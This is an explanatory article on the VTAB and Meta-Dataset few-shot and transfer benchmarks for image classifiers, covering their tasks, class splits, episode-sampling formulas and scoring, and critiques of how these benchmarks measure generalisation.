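# VTAB and Meta-Dataset: few-shot and transfer benchmarks for vision models and what they show about generalisation

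## What do few-shot and transfer benchmarks ask of a vision model?

The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) and Meta-Dataset are collections of image-classification tasks that measure how well a vision model learns something new from few labelled images. Two teams of researchers, most of them at Google, released them in 2019. In image classification, a model assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat or dog, or healthy or diseased retina. The neural networks that do this well have usually needed a great many labelled examples, but labelling costs money, and sometimes the pictures themselves are scarce, as with rare species (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*).

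### The vocabulary, with five mushrooms

Suppose a mycologist wants a program that tells five species of mushroom apart, and has three photographs of each. Fifteen photographs are far too few to train a neural network from scratch, so the network first learns from a large general dataset and is then adapted to the mushrooms. The first stage is called pre-training, and it has usually been done on ImageNet, whose standard version holds about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. VTAB calls this stage "upstream", and the mushroom problem is then the downstream task. The second stage mostly reuses the network's features, the long list of numbers that its layers compute from a picture. After good pre-training, pictures of similar things tend to get similar numbers.

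The mycologist can use the fifteen photographs in several ways. A linear probe takes the least compute. It keeps every weight of the pre-trained network frozen and trains a single linear classifier on the features the network extracts from the photographs. Fine-tuning also adjusts the network's own weights, which allows more flexibility but also more opportunity to fit details of these fifteen pictures that are unrelated to the species, such as a mossy background. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is a middle option that trains only a small set of added or selected weights.

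Meta-learning changes the first stage instead. The network trains on thousands of small problems like the mycologist's, so that it becomes better at learning new ones. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) established the usual format, on the principle that training conditions should match test conditions. Each small problem is called an episode. To make one, a program picks a few classes at random from a dataset, then draws a support set of labelled images from them for learning and a separate query set for testing. The number of classes is the "way" and the number of support images per class is the "shot". Our mushroom problem is therefore a 5-way 3-shot episode with 15 support images, and ten more photographs of each species would make a query set of 50. The score is the share of query images that the model classifies correctly. Random guessing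 would average 1/N in an N-way episode, or 20% here. The score from a single episode is noisy, so researchers average over many, typically 600.

Two meta-learners turn up constantly in this literature. A prototypical network averages the features of the three photographs of each species into one "prototype" and gives each query photograph the label of the nearest prototype; its weights stay as they are at test time. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) does change the weights. It starts from weights $\theta$ and takes a few small steps that reduce the error $L_S$ on the support set, each of the form

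$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_S(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Training then measures the error of the adjusted weights $\theta'$ on the query set and moves the starting point $\theta$ so that this second error falls. After many episodes $\theta$ should be a place from which a few steps are enough for a new task.

Researchers in pre-training and meta-learning use different terms for much the same things. *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021) equates VTAB's upstream and downstream tasks with Meta-Dataset's training and test tasks. In the main version of VTAB, each task comes with 1,000 labelled images, which correspond to the support set, and the original dataset's whole test set serves as the query set. So one can think of a VTAB task as a single, very large episode.

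### Four kinds of generalisation

A model's score on new images means little unless we know how much those images differ from its training images. The differences fall into roughly four levels, each harder than the last.

The first task is to classify new images of known classes. The model has learned the five species from some photographs and must name the same species in others. This is ordinary image classification, which Triantafillou and Dumoulin (2020), in *Announcing Meta-Dataset*, treat as the starting point that few-shot learning goes beyond. The Visual Decathlon, a benchmark from 2017, tests only this, since a model trains on ten datasets and then classifies held-out images from the same ten.

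Handling new classes from a known dataset is harder. Here the model has trained on other species from the same mushroom atlas. It has learned the style of the photographs and the general look of mushrooms, but it has not seen these five species. Omniglot and mini-ImageNet, the standard benchmarks before 2019, test this. So does most of Meta-Dataset, where eight of the ten datasets split their classes between training and testing.

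The difficulty of a few-shot task depends a good deal on which classes are held out of training. Vinyals and colleagues removed 118 random classes from ImageNet, trained on the rest, and got 93.2% on 5-way 1-shot episodes made from the removed classes. When they removed the 118 dog classes instead, the same method got 58.8% on episodes made from dog breeds. Training had included no dogs, but that need not account for the whole drop, because the five classes in each episode also looked much more alike.

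A third step is a new dataset, from which the model has seen no images. The mushrooms might come from a different atlas, with different cameras and light, or be drawn instead of photographed. Meta-Dataset reserves two of its ten datasets for this purpose, one of traffic signs and one of common objects. If a researcher trains on ImageNet alone, one of the benchmark's two standard settings, the other nine are all new. All 19 VTAB tasks also count as new datasets, because the rules forbid pre-training on their images. The rules do allow pre-training on the same classes, however. For example, one VTAB task is to identify breeds of pet, and a model pre-trained on ImageNet has already been trained on many images of dogs.

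It was clear before either benchmark appeared that a wider gap between training and test classes lowers accuracy. *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019) describes training on mini-ImageNet, whose 64 training classes include only three kinds of bird, and testing on CUB, a dataset of 200 kinds of bird. It also describes the reverse, training on birds and testing on general objects. Accuracy fell for every few-shot method as the gap widened.

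In the last step, the mycologist asks a new kind of question, such as how many mushrooms are in the picture or how far away the nearest one is, rather than which species they are. Meta-Dataset has no tasks of this kind, but VTAB includes them in the group it calls structured. One is to count simple shapes in a computer-drawn scene, and another is to judge the distance to the nearest vehicle in a frame from a driver's point of view. Pre-training may even hurt performance on these tasks, because a network trained to give a mushroom the same label wherever it appears may discard its position. In *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) interpret their results similarly, saying that training on ImageNet labels seemed to make networks insensitive to features that the structured tasks need.

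I would not rely too heavily on the order, because a new dataset can be easier than a familiar one if its classes are distinct and photograph well. In *Meta-Dataset*, Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained prototypical networks on ImageNet alone. The networks scored 85.3% on flowers, a new dataset, but only 50.5% on unseen ImageNet classes. Episodes from the two sources differ in their number of classes, which may explain part of the gap.

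### What was wrong with the older benchmarks

Omniglot consists of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 images of each character, each drawn by a different person. Its makers released it in 2015 to compare how people and machines learn from one example. In the original test, people saw one new character and had to find it again among 20 characters of the same alphabet, with an error rate of at most 4.5%. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) pointed out that most of the neural networks that seemed to have caught up by the end of the decade had been tested on an easier task. This popular version mixed characters from different alphabets and multiplied the training classes by counting rotated characters as new ones. When Lake and colleagues retrained a prototypical network on the original task, its error rate was 13.7%, compared with 4.0% on the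 easier one.

Mini-ImageNet comes from the Matching Networks paper. It has 100 ImageNet classes with 600 images each, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels so the whole set fits in a computer's memory. Vinyals and colleagues trained on 80 classes and tested on 20. Later work mostly followed a split by Sachin Ravi and Hugo Larochelle, which has 64 classes for training, 16 for validation (choosing settings) and 20 for testing.

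Triantafillou and colleagues thought that Omniglot and mini-ImageNet were close to being unable to separate better methods from worse ones. Nearly every method scored very high on Omniglot, and recent methods performed about equally on mini-ImageNet once their networks had the same capacity. Figures from Chen and colleagues support this. With the same four-layer network, six methods scored between 62.5% and 66.6% on 5-way 5-shot episodes, and one of the six was plain pre-training with a new linear classifier on top. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?* (Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) collects results in which a larger network alone raised the score of prototypical networks from 71.3% to 80.5%.

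Meta-Dataset raised three narrower objections to the older benchmarks. Their episodes all had the same number of classes and images, for example five classes with five images each, while real problems vary in size and rarely have the same number of images in every class. They tested models only on new classes from a dataset already used in training. They also did not account for how the classes in an episode relate to one another, although telling dogs from chairs is a different task from telling dog breeds apart.

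The second objection has the most direct evidence. When Chen and colleagues trained on mini-ImageNet and tested on birds, plain pre-training with a new classifier reached 65.6% and beat every meta-learner in the comparison. A benchmark that trains and tests on the same dataset could not have shown this. The third objection still applied after 2019. *Few-Shot Image Classification Benchmarks are Too Far From Reality* (2022) found that tieredImageNet, a larger relative of mini-ImageNet, still tested mostly coarse distinctions, unlike the industrial problems its authors had encountered. It proposed a dataset of Danish fungi as a better test, so the mycologist example is less artificial than it may seem.

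VTAB addressed a different problem, which was how researchers evaluated pre-trained networks. They commonly froze the network, trained a linear probe, and reported its accuracy on ImageNet or a few other sets of everyday photographs, such as CIFAR and Pascal VOC. Zhai and colleagues objected to both the narrow choice of images and the probe itself. Researchers often trained the probe on the same dataset they had used for pre-training, now with all its labels, so the results showed little about learning from few examples.

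A linear probe also uses only the information in the features that a straight-line boundary can separate. With 1,000 labels per task, the same ImageNet network averaged 57.3% on VTAB under a linear probe and 65.6% after fine-tuning. The gap differed between networks, enough to change their ranking. The image-recognising half of one image generator beat two self-supervised networks (trained without human labels) under the probe, but clearly lost to both after fine-tuning.

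### Learned now, or learned before?

If the program names a query mushroom correctly, it may have learned from the three support photographs what sets that species apart. Or it may already have been able to tell the five species apart, and needed the photographs only to match each group to its name.

Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, examined this question using MAML, the method designed to change a model's weights for each task. They trained the model normally, then froze every layer except the last at test time. The last layer has to change because "class 1" might be a frog in one episode and a cupcake in the next. Accuracy on 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet fell from 63.1% to 61.0%, so nearly all of the performance came from features learned before the episode began.

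Huang and colleagues went further and hid the support labels. They grouped the support images by similarity and used the true labels only to give each group its best-fitting name. On 5-way 5-shot Omniglot this scored 99.1%, compared with 99.7% for a prototypical network with labels. On mini-ImageNet the scores were 69.9% without labels and 80.5% with them. Triantafillou and Dumoulin make the same criticism of mini-ImageNet, but argue that Meta-Dataset does require rapid adaptation. Their argument has some support. With training on ImageNet only, hiding the labels cut accuracy on Meta-Dataset's fungi from 35.3% to 18.1%, and on its traffic signs from 46.1% to 22.0%. But Meta-Dataset's episodes can hold dozens of classes of unequal size, which are harder to group for any model. A model can also depend on the labels without changing its features.

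Reusing old features is legitimate and is the reason for pre-training, but few-shot scores mislead when the model has already learned the test classes. In the dog experiment, Vinyals and colleagues also ran a classifier trained on every ImageNet class, including dogs. It scored about 99% on the episodes where their own method got 58.8%, though it had learned nothing from the support images. From the scores alone, it would look like a much better few-shot learner. Anyone could check the list of training classes in that 2016 experiment. This is harder with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a large undisclosed collection of captioned images. When Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) made CLIP unlearn the test classes in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, the score for one popular way of adapting it fell from 71.4% to 15.3%.

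## How is VTAB built and scored?

VTAB is designed to measure how well a model performs on tasks it was not prepared for. It is meant to be a practical test that approximates a formula for the ideal score.

### The ideal score

Zhai and colleagues define the score of a learning algorithm $A$, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$S_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim P_T}\big[\mathrm{acc}_T(f_T)\big], \qquad \text{where } f_T = A(D_T^n).$$

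Here $T$ is a task, such as telling the mycologist's five mushrooms apart, and $D_T^n$ is a set of $n$ labelled images from that task. The algorithm $A$ takes these images and returns a classifier, $f_T$. The evaluation $\mathrm{acc}_T$ gives the classifier a number, which in VTAB is its accuracy on the task's test images. $P_T$ is a probability distribution over tasks, and $\mathbb{E}_{T \sim P_T}$ is the average over tasks drawn from it. The score is therefore the expected accuracy on a randomly drawn task when $n$ labelled images are available.

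An "algorithm" here is a pre-trained network together with the procedure that adapts it, so the same network counts as two different algorithms when adapted with a linear probe and with fine-tuning. Pre-training finishes before the algorithm receives $D_T^n$, and the formula doesn't penalise it. In the main version of the benchmark, VTAB-1k, $n$ is 1,000, which Zhai and colleagues regard as a modest number of examples to label. A second version, VTAB-full, gives the algorithm each task's whole training set, from about 2,000 images of flowers to more than 660,000 of computer-drawn shapes.

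The VTAB paper defines the distribution $P_T$ only informally, as "Tasks that a human can solve, from visual input alone." The requirement of visual input alone rules out tasks that need outside knowledge, such as the paper's example of sorting objects by how their names are spelled.

Zhai and colleagues would have liked to draw a fresh task at random from this distribution for every evaluation. That is possible in simulated worlds, but real vision tasks are expensive to collect, so they picked 19 by hand and used the average score on those to estimate the expected score over the distribution. Using the same tasks for every model makes comparisons less noisy, but it also risks meta-overfitting, in which researchers tune their methods to these 19 tasks until the gains no longer carry over to others.

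Hand-picking the tasks could also bias the score. The average over the 19 tasks is a fair estimate of the ideal score only if the tasks represent $P_T$ without bias, which Zhai and colleagues state as an assumption. $P_T$ is defined so loosely that this assumption seems hard to check. The choice of tasks matters, since *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found that the ranking of 32 models changed depending on which task groups counted towards the score.

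### The 19 tasks

The natural group uses pictures from ordinary cameras, with tasks that range from identifying dog breeds to recognising textures and house numbers. The specialized group has two tasks with images of the ground taken from above and two with medical images. People can recognise the structures in these images, but some assumptions that hold for everyday photographs fail here. For example, a satellite image has no natural "up". The structured tasks involve predicting counts, positions, angles and distances, mostly in artificial scenes that are simple for a person but look very different from ImageNet images.

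| Group | Task | What the model must decide | Classes | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Caltech101 | Kind of object, or background clutter | 102 | 6,084 |
| Natural | CIFAR-100 | Kind of object in a tiny photograph | 100 | 10,000 |
| Natural | DTD | Kind of texture, such as banded or porous | 47 | 1,880 |
| Natural | Flowers102 | Kind of flower | 102 | 6,149 |
| Natural | Pets | Breed of cat or dog | 37 | 3,669 |
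| Natural | Sun397 | Kind of scene, such as river or staircase | 397 | 21,750 |
| Natural | SVHN | Digit in a house number | 10 | 26,032 |
| Specialized | EuroSAT | Land use in a satellite image | 10 | 5,400 |
| Specialized | Resisc45 | Kind of place in an aerial image | 45 | 6,300 |
| Specialized | Patch Camelyon | Whether lymph-node tissue contains metastatic cancer | 2 | 32,768 |
| Specialized | Retinopathy | Severity of diabetic eye disease | 5 | 42,670 |
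| Structured | Clevr-count | Number of objects in a scene | 8 | 15,000 |
| Structured | Clevr-distance | Distance to the nearest object | 6 | 15,000 |
| Structured | dSprites-location | Horizontal position of a shape | 16 | 73,728 |
| Structured | dSprites-orientation | Angle of a shape | 16 | 73,728 |
| Structured | SmallNORB-azimuth | Horizontal angle of a toy | 18 | 12,150 |
| Structured | SmallNORB-elevation | Height angle of the camera | 9 | 12,150 |
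| Structured | DMLab | Distance to an object in a maze, and whether its reward is positive or negative | 6 | 22,735 |
| Structured | KITTI-distance | Distance to the nearest vehicle | 4 | 711 |

The class counts come from Zhai and colleagues. The test-set sizes come from *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025), a paper on combining features from several pre-trained models. That paper and *FlexLoRA* (2026), which presents a parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, both list 18 classes for SmallNORB-elevation, but the correct number is nine because the camera angles run from 30 to 70 degrees in steps of five.

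With 1,000 labels per task, the number of images per class depends on how many classes the task has. Patch Camelyon gets about 500 per class if its two classes are equally common, while CIFAR-100 gets ten and Sun397 only two or three. A random draw of 1,000 images from 397 equally common classes would leave a classifier with no training examples for about 32 of them. Only some VTAB-1k tasks are therefore few-shot in the sense used for episodes.

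### Turning measurements into classes

Several of these problems involve a continuous quantity, such as the horizontal position of a shape or the distance to a car. Zhai and colleagues turned them into classification tasks by cutting each scale into intervals, or bins, and making each bin a class. For dSprites-location they divided the horizontal coordinate into 16 bins, so random guessing scores about 6%. The azimuth task has 18 bins of 20 degrees each. Counting needs no bins, since each possible number of objects can be its own class.

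KITTI-distance has four classes. In the first three, the nearest vehicle is up to 8 metres away, between 8 and 20 metres away, or more than 20 metres away, and the fourth is for pictures without a vehicle. The boundaries are in VTAB's code, and a contributor to a test suite for CLIP worked them out in *Potential using mis-ordered KITTI prompt*, a GitHub discussion that the user haooooooqi started in 2022. A model that does well on this task can tell near from far, but may not be able to measure a distance.

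The conversion lets researchers use the same network design, training procedure and search for settings on all 19 tasks, changing only the number of outputs. Otherwise they would need different methods for each kind of problem, and a difference in scores might come from those methods. But the conversion also discards the order of the bins. If a shape is in bin 7, a model that answers 8 gets no more credit than one that answers 16. Similarly, in grading eye disease, mistaking "mild" for "moderate" counts the same as mistaking it for the most severe grade. Problems that require an answer for every pixel, such as tracing the outline of a tumour, do not fit this format, and VTAB includes none.

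### From 1,000 labels to one score

The VTAB-1k procedure goes as follows, with KITTI-distance as the example and fine-tuning as the method of adaptation:

1. Take the pre-trained network and give it a new last layer with four outputs, one for each class.
2. Train a copy of it on 800 labelled images for each combination of settings in the search. These settings, called hyperparameters, include the size of the training steps and the length of training.
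3. Test the copies on the other 200 labelled images, the validation set, and keep the combination that does best.
4. Go back to the pre-trained network and train it with that combination on all 1,000 images.
5. Measure accuracy on the task's full test set, which for KITTI-distance has 711 images.
6. Run the final evaluation with three random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, and take the median.
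7. Do the same for the other 18 tasks and take the plain average of the 19 results.

Settings may differ from task to task, but they must be chosen from the same list of candidates. For example, researchers often flip training images left to right to add variety. This does no harm to pictures of pets, but it moves a dSprites shape to the other side of the frame and makes its location label wrong. VTAB does not allow researchers to turn flipping off by hand for that one task. The larger of the two searches in the original study included flipping as an option for every task, so that it could be accepted or rejected based on results on the validation images.

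The split into 800 and 200 is a convenience. Researchers may use the 1,000 images however they like, but they may not use others to choose settings. The original paper is inconsistent on this point. Its main text describes the procedure above, but in an appendix Zhai and colleagues write that their smaller search chose settings for the 1,000-image runs on each task's regular validation set, which contains between about 300 and more than 73,000 images. They call this "somewhat unrealistic" but defend it as a way to reduce noise, citing earlier work in which a small validation set led to the same conclusions. If the appendix is right, the first published VTAB-1k scores relied on more than 1,000 labels per task.

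Later papers vary the procedure, so two papers that report VTAB-1k results may not have run quite the same test. *Fantastic Features* and *FlexLoRA* tune on a split of 800 and 200 images, then train the final model on all 1,000. *LOFT* (2026), another PEFT method, adapts on 800 images, selects on 200 and averages five seeds. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) also trains on 800 images but chooses its model on "a held-out or official validation split", and an official split can be far larger than VTAB-1k allows.

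### What the average hides

Each task contributes 1/19 of the final score, so the seven natural tasks make up 37% of it, the four specialized tasks 21% and the eight structured tasks 42%. Clevr, dSprites and SmallNORB each count twice because they supply two tasks each. A task's weight does not depend on the size of its test set, so one KITTI image affects the final score about as much as 100 images from one of the dSprites tasks.

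Some later papers average the three group averages instead, which gives each group a third of the weight. *Adapters Strike Back* (Steitz and Roth, 2024) uses this average and reports 74.2% for full fine-tuning of a widely used network. With the original weights, the same results would average about 71.5%. The difference comes entirely from the weighting, so it is worth checking which average a paper uses.

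Model scores also vary more on some tasks than on others. In the original study's smaller search, they ranged from 7.4% to 89.1% on Pets but only from 59.7% to 73.6% on Retinopathy. Pets scores therefore distinguished good models from bad ones much more clearly, although both tasks have the same nominal weight.

The best Retinopathy scores suggest another weakness of plain accuracy. Two networks from image generators shared the top score of 73.6%, although they were among the weaker models overall. When Zhai and colleagues trained linear probes on the full dataset, five other models also scored exactly 73.6%. Most likely, about that share of the test images belongs to the most common class, and these models gave every image that label. A model may therefore reach a respectable score without being able to recognise the disease. Zhai and colleagues also tried a measure that gives each class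 equal weight, but their overall ranking of models did not change.

### What is forbidden and what is free

The only constraint on pre-training given by the official project page, Google Research's *task adaptation*, is that it must not use the evaluation datasets. This covers images as well as labels, so a researcher may not pre-train on the Pets photographs even with the breed names removed. Houlsby and Zhai (2019), in *The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, add that an algorithm must not contain task-specific logic. Both rules follow from treating the 19 tasks as an unseen test set. Training on several of the tasks together is also not allowed, since someone with a new task would not have the other 18 datasets.

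VTAB allows almost everything else. Pre-training may use any other images, with or without labels, whereas the Visual Decathlon forbids outside data. VTAB-1k also sets no limit on the resources used, as *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) points out. Models can be adapted to the tasks by any method. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks because that usually worked best, but *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) keeps its networks frozen and trains only probes on their outputs.

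VTAB bans the use of evaluation data in pre-training, so the same images can't appear in both pre-training and the test, but the same classes can. A model may therefore do well on Pets mainly because it learned the classes in pre-training, with little help from the 1,000 labelled images.

### Can people solve the tasks?

The definition of $P_T$ refers to what people can do, so Zhai and colleagues tested people on six of the tasks. The raters saw 20 examples of each class and had to work out what distinguished the classes without being told, for example, that it was the number of objects. Each rater then classified 50 to 100 new images. The results cover 1,000 images per task, except for DMLab, which has 534.

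| Task | Examples shown | Random guessing | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 740 | 2.7% | 63.1% |
| DTD | 940 | 2.1% | 64.0% |
| Patch Camelyon | 40 | 50.0% | 68.0% |
| EuroSAT | 200 | 10.0% | 86.5% |
| DMLab | 60 | 33.3% | 49.0% |
| Clevr-count | 160 | 12.5% | 99.0% |

People beat random guessing on every task they tried, so they could learn something from the examples alone. Houlsby and Zhai write that people can solve all the VTAB tasks "relatively easily" after a few examples. That is true of counting but overstates the result on DMLab, where people scored 49.0% and guessing gives 33.3%. The raters also had an easier version of DMLab, with three distances and no need to judge the kind of object, because there were too many object types to learn from 20 examples per class. Zhai and colleagues attribute the low scores to noise in DMLab and subtle distinctions in Patch Camelyon. People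 were not tested on the other 13 tasks, some of which, such as grading eye disease and sorting angles into 16 or 18 bins, may be harder for an untrained person.

Zhai and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare people with machines, because the raters saw different numbers of examples from the models and their score is an average over classes instead of plain accuracy. Still, a network pre-trained on ImageNet labels, which include many dog breeds, did better than the raters on Pets in VTAB-1k, scoring 89.1% against 63.1%. The raters, who already knew how to count, scored 99.0% on Clevr-count, against 41.8% for the network.

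## How is Meta-Dataset built and scored?

Meta-Dataset generates as many new tasks as a researcher wants from ten existing image datasets, whereas VTAB gives every model the same 19 tasks. The tasks, called episodes, vary in the number of classes, the number of labelled images and how evenly those images are spread across the classes.

### Ten datasets, split by class

Triantafillou and colleagues chose ten datasets that are free and easy to obtain. They cover both natural and human-made things, and some have much more finely divided classes than others. Each episode takes all its classes from a single dataset.

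| Dataset | What the model must tell apart | Training classes | Validation classes | Test classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Objects and animals in photographs | 712 | 158 | 130 |
| Omniglot | Handwritten characters | 883 | 81 | 659 |
| Aircraft | Models of aircraft | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Birds | Species of bird | 140 | 30 | 30 |
| Textures | Kinds of texture | 33 | 7 | 7 |
| Quick Draw | Sketches from a drawing game | 241 | 52 | 52 |
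| Fungi | Species of wild mushroom | 994 | 200 | 200 |
| VGG Flower | Kinds of flower | 71 | 15 | 16 |
| Traffic Signs | German road signs | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| MSCOCO | Common objects, cropped out of photographs | 0 | 40 | 40 |

These counts come from the project's code page, where Triantafillou and colleagues list 100 aircraft classes and 1,394 fungi classes. In their paper, they report 102 and "nearly 1,500".

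Eight of the datasets supply training classes, and most split their classes roughly 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Omniglot instead keeps its original split by alphabet, with 25 alphabets for training, five for validation and 20 for testing, so about 41% of its characters are test classes. Traffic Signs and MSCOCO supply no training classes.

The splits keep training and test classes apart only within each dataset. ImageNet also contains birds, and Triantafillou and colleagues found 43 of its photographs in the Birds dataset. They removed those, along with 378 that appear in Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. However, ImageNet's bird classes stayed in its training set, so a model trained only on ImageNet has already been trained on birds before it is tested on the 30 test species.

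Researchers later added more datasets. *Fast and Flexible Multi-Task Classification Using Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes* (Requeima, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) also tested on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Many papers now report all 13 datasets. *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* (Xu, Frank and Holmes, 2025) used 17, adding pictures of food, crop disease, skin lesions, chest X-rays and land seen from above, and leaving out ImageNet.

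### Cutting ImageNet along its family tree

Triantafillou and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes using WordNet, a database that links concepts by "is a" relations (a beagle is a dog, and a dog is a carnivore). A random split would have put some dog breeds in training and others in the test. They built a graph with the ImageNet classes at the bottom and broader concepts above them, then assigned the 158 classes under "carnivore" to validation, the 130 under "device" to testing, and the remaining 712 to training.

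This makes the ImageNet part of the test stricter, much as holding out all the dogs did in the 2016 experiment by Vinyals and colleagues. It also makes it narrower, since the ImageNet score in Meta-Dataset covers only devices. The ImageNet validation classes are narrower still, since they are all carnivores. In the original study, only these classes were used to choose settings, including network size and image resolution, even when training drew on all the datasets. The settings used for recognising handwriting and road signs were therefore the ones that worked best for telling carnivores apart. Triantafillou and colleagues justified this by arguing that performance on ImageNet usually predicts performance on other datasets.

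The split also causes a practical problem. Most downloadable networks have been trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the devices held out for testing, so their scores on the ImageNet episodes would be weak evidence of how well they learn new classes. Xu and colleagues therefore left ImageNet out of their tests.

### Two training settings

A researcher can train on ImageNet's 712 training classes alone or on all 3,144 training classes from eight datasets. With all eight in training, Traffic Signs and MSCOCO are the only datasets new to the model.

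Meta-Dataset allows any method of learning from the training classes. In the original study, the meta-learners trained on episodes generated by the same program as the test episodes. Each training episode was equally likely to come from any of the datasets, so the 33 texture classes supplied about as many episodes as the 994 fungus classes. The ordinary classifiers trained on a single classification task that combined the classes of all the datasets. Either kind of model could start from weights pre-trained on ImageNet.

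Averaging over known and new datasets can hide a large difference between methods. In *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters*, Li, Liu and Bilen (2021) compared a new method with an earlier one of theirs. Both start from the same network, trained on all eight datasets. The earlier method learns a single transformation of the finished features for each episode, while the newer one also trains small layers added inside the network. The added layers made no difference to the average on new classes from the eight training datasets, where both methods scored 80.4%, but raised it from 70.6% to 78.1% on the five new datasets (Traffic Signs, MSCOCO and the three later additions).

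### Choosing the classes

To make an episode, the program starts with a dataset, which it picks at random during training. For testing, the researcher runs the same number of episodes on each dataset. The program then chooses the classes by a rule that depends on the dataset.

For datasets other than ImageNet and Omniglot, the program draws the number of classes uniformly between five and 50, or between five and the number in the split if it has fewer than 50. It then picks that many classes at random. A test episode from Fungi can have 50 species, while one from Textures has at most seven classes because its test split has only seven.

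All the characters in an Omniglot episode come from one alphabet, as in the original Omniglot test. The program picks an alphabet at random, draws the number of classes, up to the number of characters in that alphabet, and then picks the characters.

For ImageNet, the program picks a random concept in the WordNet graph that has between five and 392 classes beneath it. The episode uses all of those classes if there are 50 or fewer, and a random 50 otherwise. A narrow concept such as "musical instrument" gives a set of similar classes, while a broad one gives a mixture. The upper limit excludes concepts too broad to mean much, and 392 is the lowest limit that still lets every class appear in an episode. The limit can only affect training, since the validation and test parts of the graph contain 158 and 130 classes.

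The WordNet rule is meant to vary how fine the distinctions are, on the assumption that finer ones are harder. Triantafillou and colleagues checked this with two-class episodes, measuring how far up the graph the nearest concept covering both classes lies. Accuracy tended to be lower for closely related pairs in the training part, but they found no clear trend in the test part and suggest that the devices in it are not varied enough to show one.

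### Choosing the images

After choosing the classes, the program sets how many images each contributes. Let $C$ be the set of chosen classes and $n_c$ the number of images of class $c$ in the dataset. The brackets $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ mean rounding down to a whole number, and $\lceil\ \rceil$ mean rounding up.

The query set comes first. Every class contributes the same number of query images,

$$q = \min\Big\{10,\ \min_{c \in C} \lfloor 0.5\, n_c \rfloor\Big\},$$

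which is ten unless the smallest class has fewer than 20 images. Taking at most half of the smallest class leaves enough for the support set. The equal numbers mean that each class counts equally in the score, however rare it was among the labelled examples.

Next comes a budget for the whole support set:

$$|S| = \min\Big\{500,\ \sum_{c \in C} \big\lceil \beta \min\{100,\ n_c - q\} \big\rceil\Big\}.$$

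For each class, the program multiplies the number of images left, capped at 100, by $\beta$, a random fraction between 0 and 1 that is the same for all classes in the episode. It rounds the result up, so the budget includes at least one image per class. A small $\beta$ produces an episode with few examples even when the dataset is large.

The program then divides the budget. The share of class $c$ is

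$$R_c = \frac{e^{\alpha_c}\, n_c}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\alpha_{c'}}\, n_{c'}},$$

where $\alpha_c$ is a random noise term between $\log 0.5$ and $\log 2$. Without noise, the shares would simply follow the sizes of the classes. The noise can make a class count as anything from half to twice its real size. Triantafillou and colleagues wanted the imbalance to be realistic, and they assumed that a class with many images in a dataset is also common in the world. That is plausible for photographs of wild mushrooms. It does nothing for Aircraft, where every class has 100 images and all the imbalance comes from the noise.

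Finally, the number of support images for class $c$, its shot, is

$$k_c = \min\big\{\lfloor R_c\,(|S| - |C|) \rfloor + 1,\ \ n_c - q\big\}.$$

The program sets aside one image for each class, divides the rest of the budget among the classes according to their shares, and never takes more images from a class than the class has left. It picks the images at random.

### A worked episode

Suppose the mycologist's five species have 40, 60, 80, 120 and 200 photographs, $\beta$ is 0.1, and all the noise terms are zero. Half of the smallest class is 20, which is above the limit of ten, so the query set has ten photographs per species, or 50 in all.

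| Images of the species | Left after the query set | Added to the budget | Share $R_c$ | Share of the 30 spare images | Shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 3 | 0.08 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 60 | 50 | 5 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 80 | 70 | 7 | 0.16 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 120 | 110 | 10 | 0.24 | 7.2 | 8 |
| 200 | 190 | 10 | 0.40 | 12.0 | 13 |
| **Total: 500** | **450** | **35** | **1.00** | **30.0** | **33** |

The two largest species each add ten to the budget because at most 100 images per class count towards it. Setting aside one image per species leaves 30 of the 35 to divide. The program rounds each share down before adding the one set aside, and the fractions it drops (0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2) add up to two images, so the support set has 33 images instead of 35. A species' contribution to the budget does not determine its share of the support set. The largest species, for example, adds ten images to the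 budget and receives 13.

Other random draws would give different episodes from the same species. If the noise halved the weight of the largest species and left the others unchanged, the shots would be 4, 5, 7, 10 and 8. Each species would have a single labelled photograph if $\beta$ were 0.01 or below, and the budget would be 350 if $\beta$ were 1.

### How few is few?

Support sets often contain several hundred images. If every class has plenty of images, an episode with ten classes reaches the limit of 500 for about half of all values of $\beta$, and one with 50 classes reaches it for about nine in ten. Xu and colleagues took the class and image counts for their 600 test episodes per dataset from Meta-Dataset's own program. Averaged over the nine original datasets other than ImageNet, their episodes had about 18 classes and 330 support images, with about 24 images per class.

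Omniglot has the fewest support images per class, with fewer than five per character and an average of 89 per episode. The query set takes ten of the 20 drawings of each character. Textures has the most, with about 47 support images per class. Every dataset also produced some episodes with one support image per class, so the benchmark covers very small support sets, but these episodes have little weight in the average.

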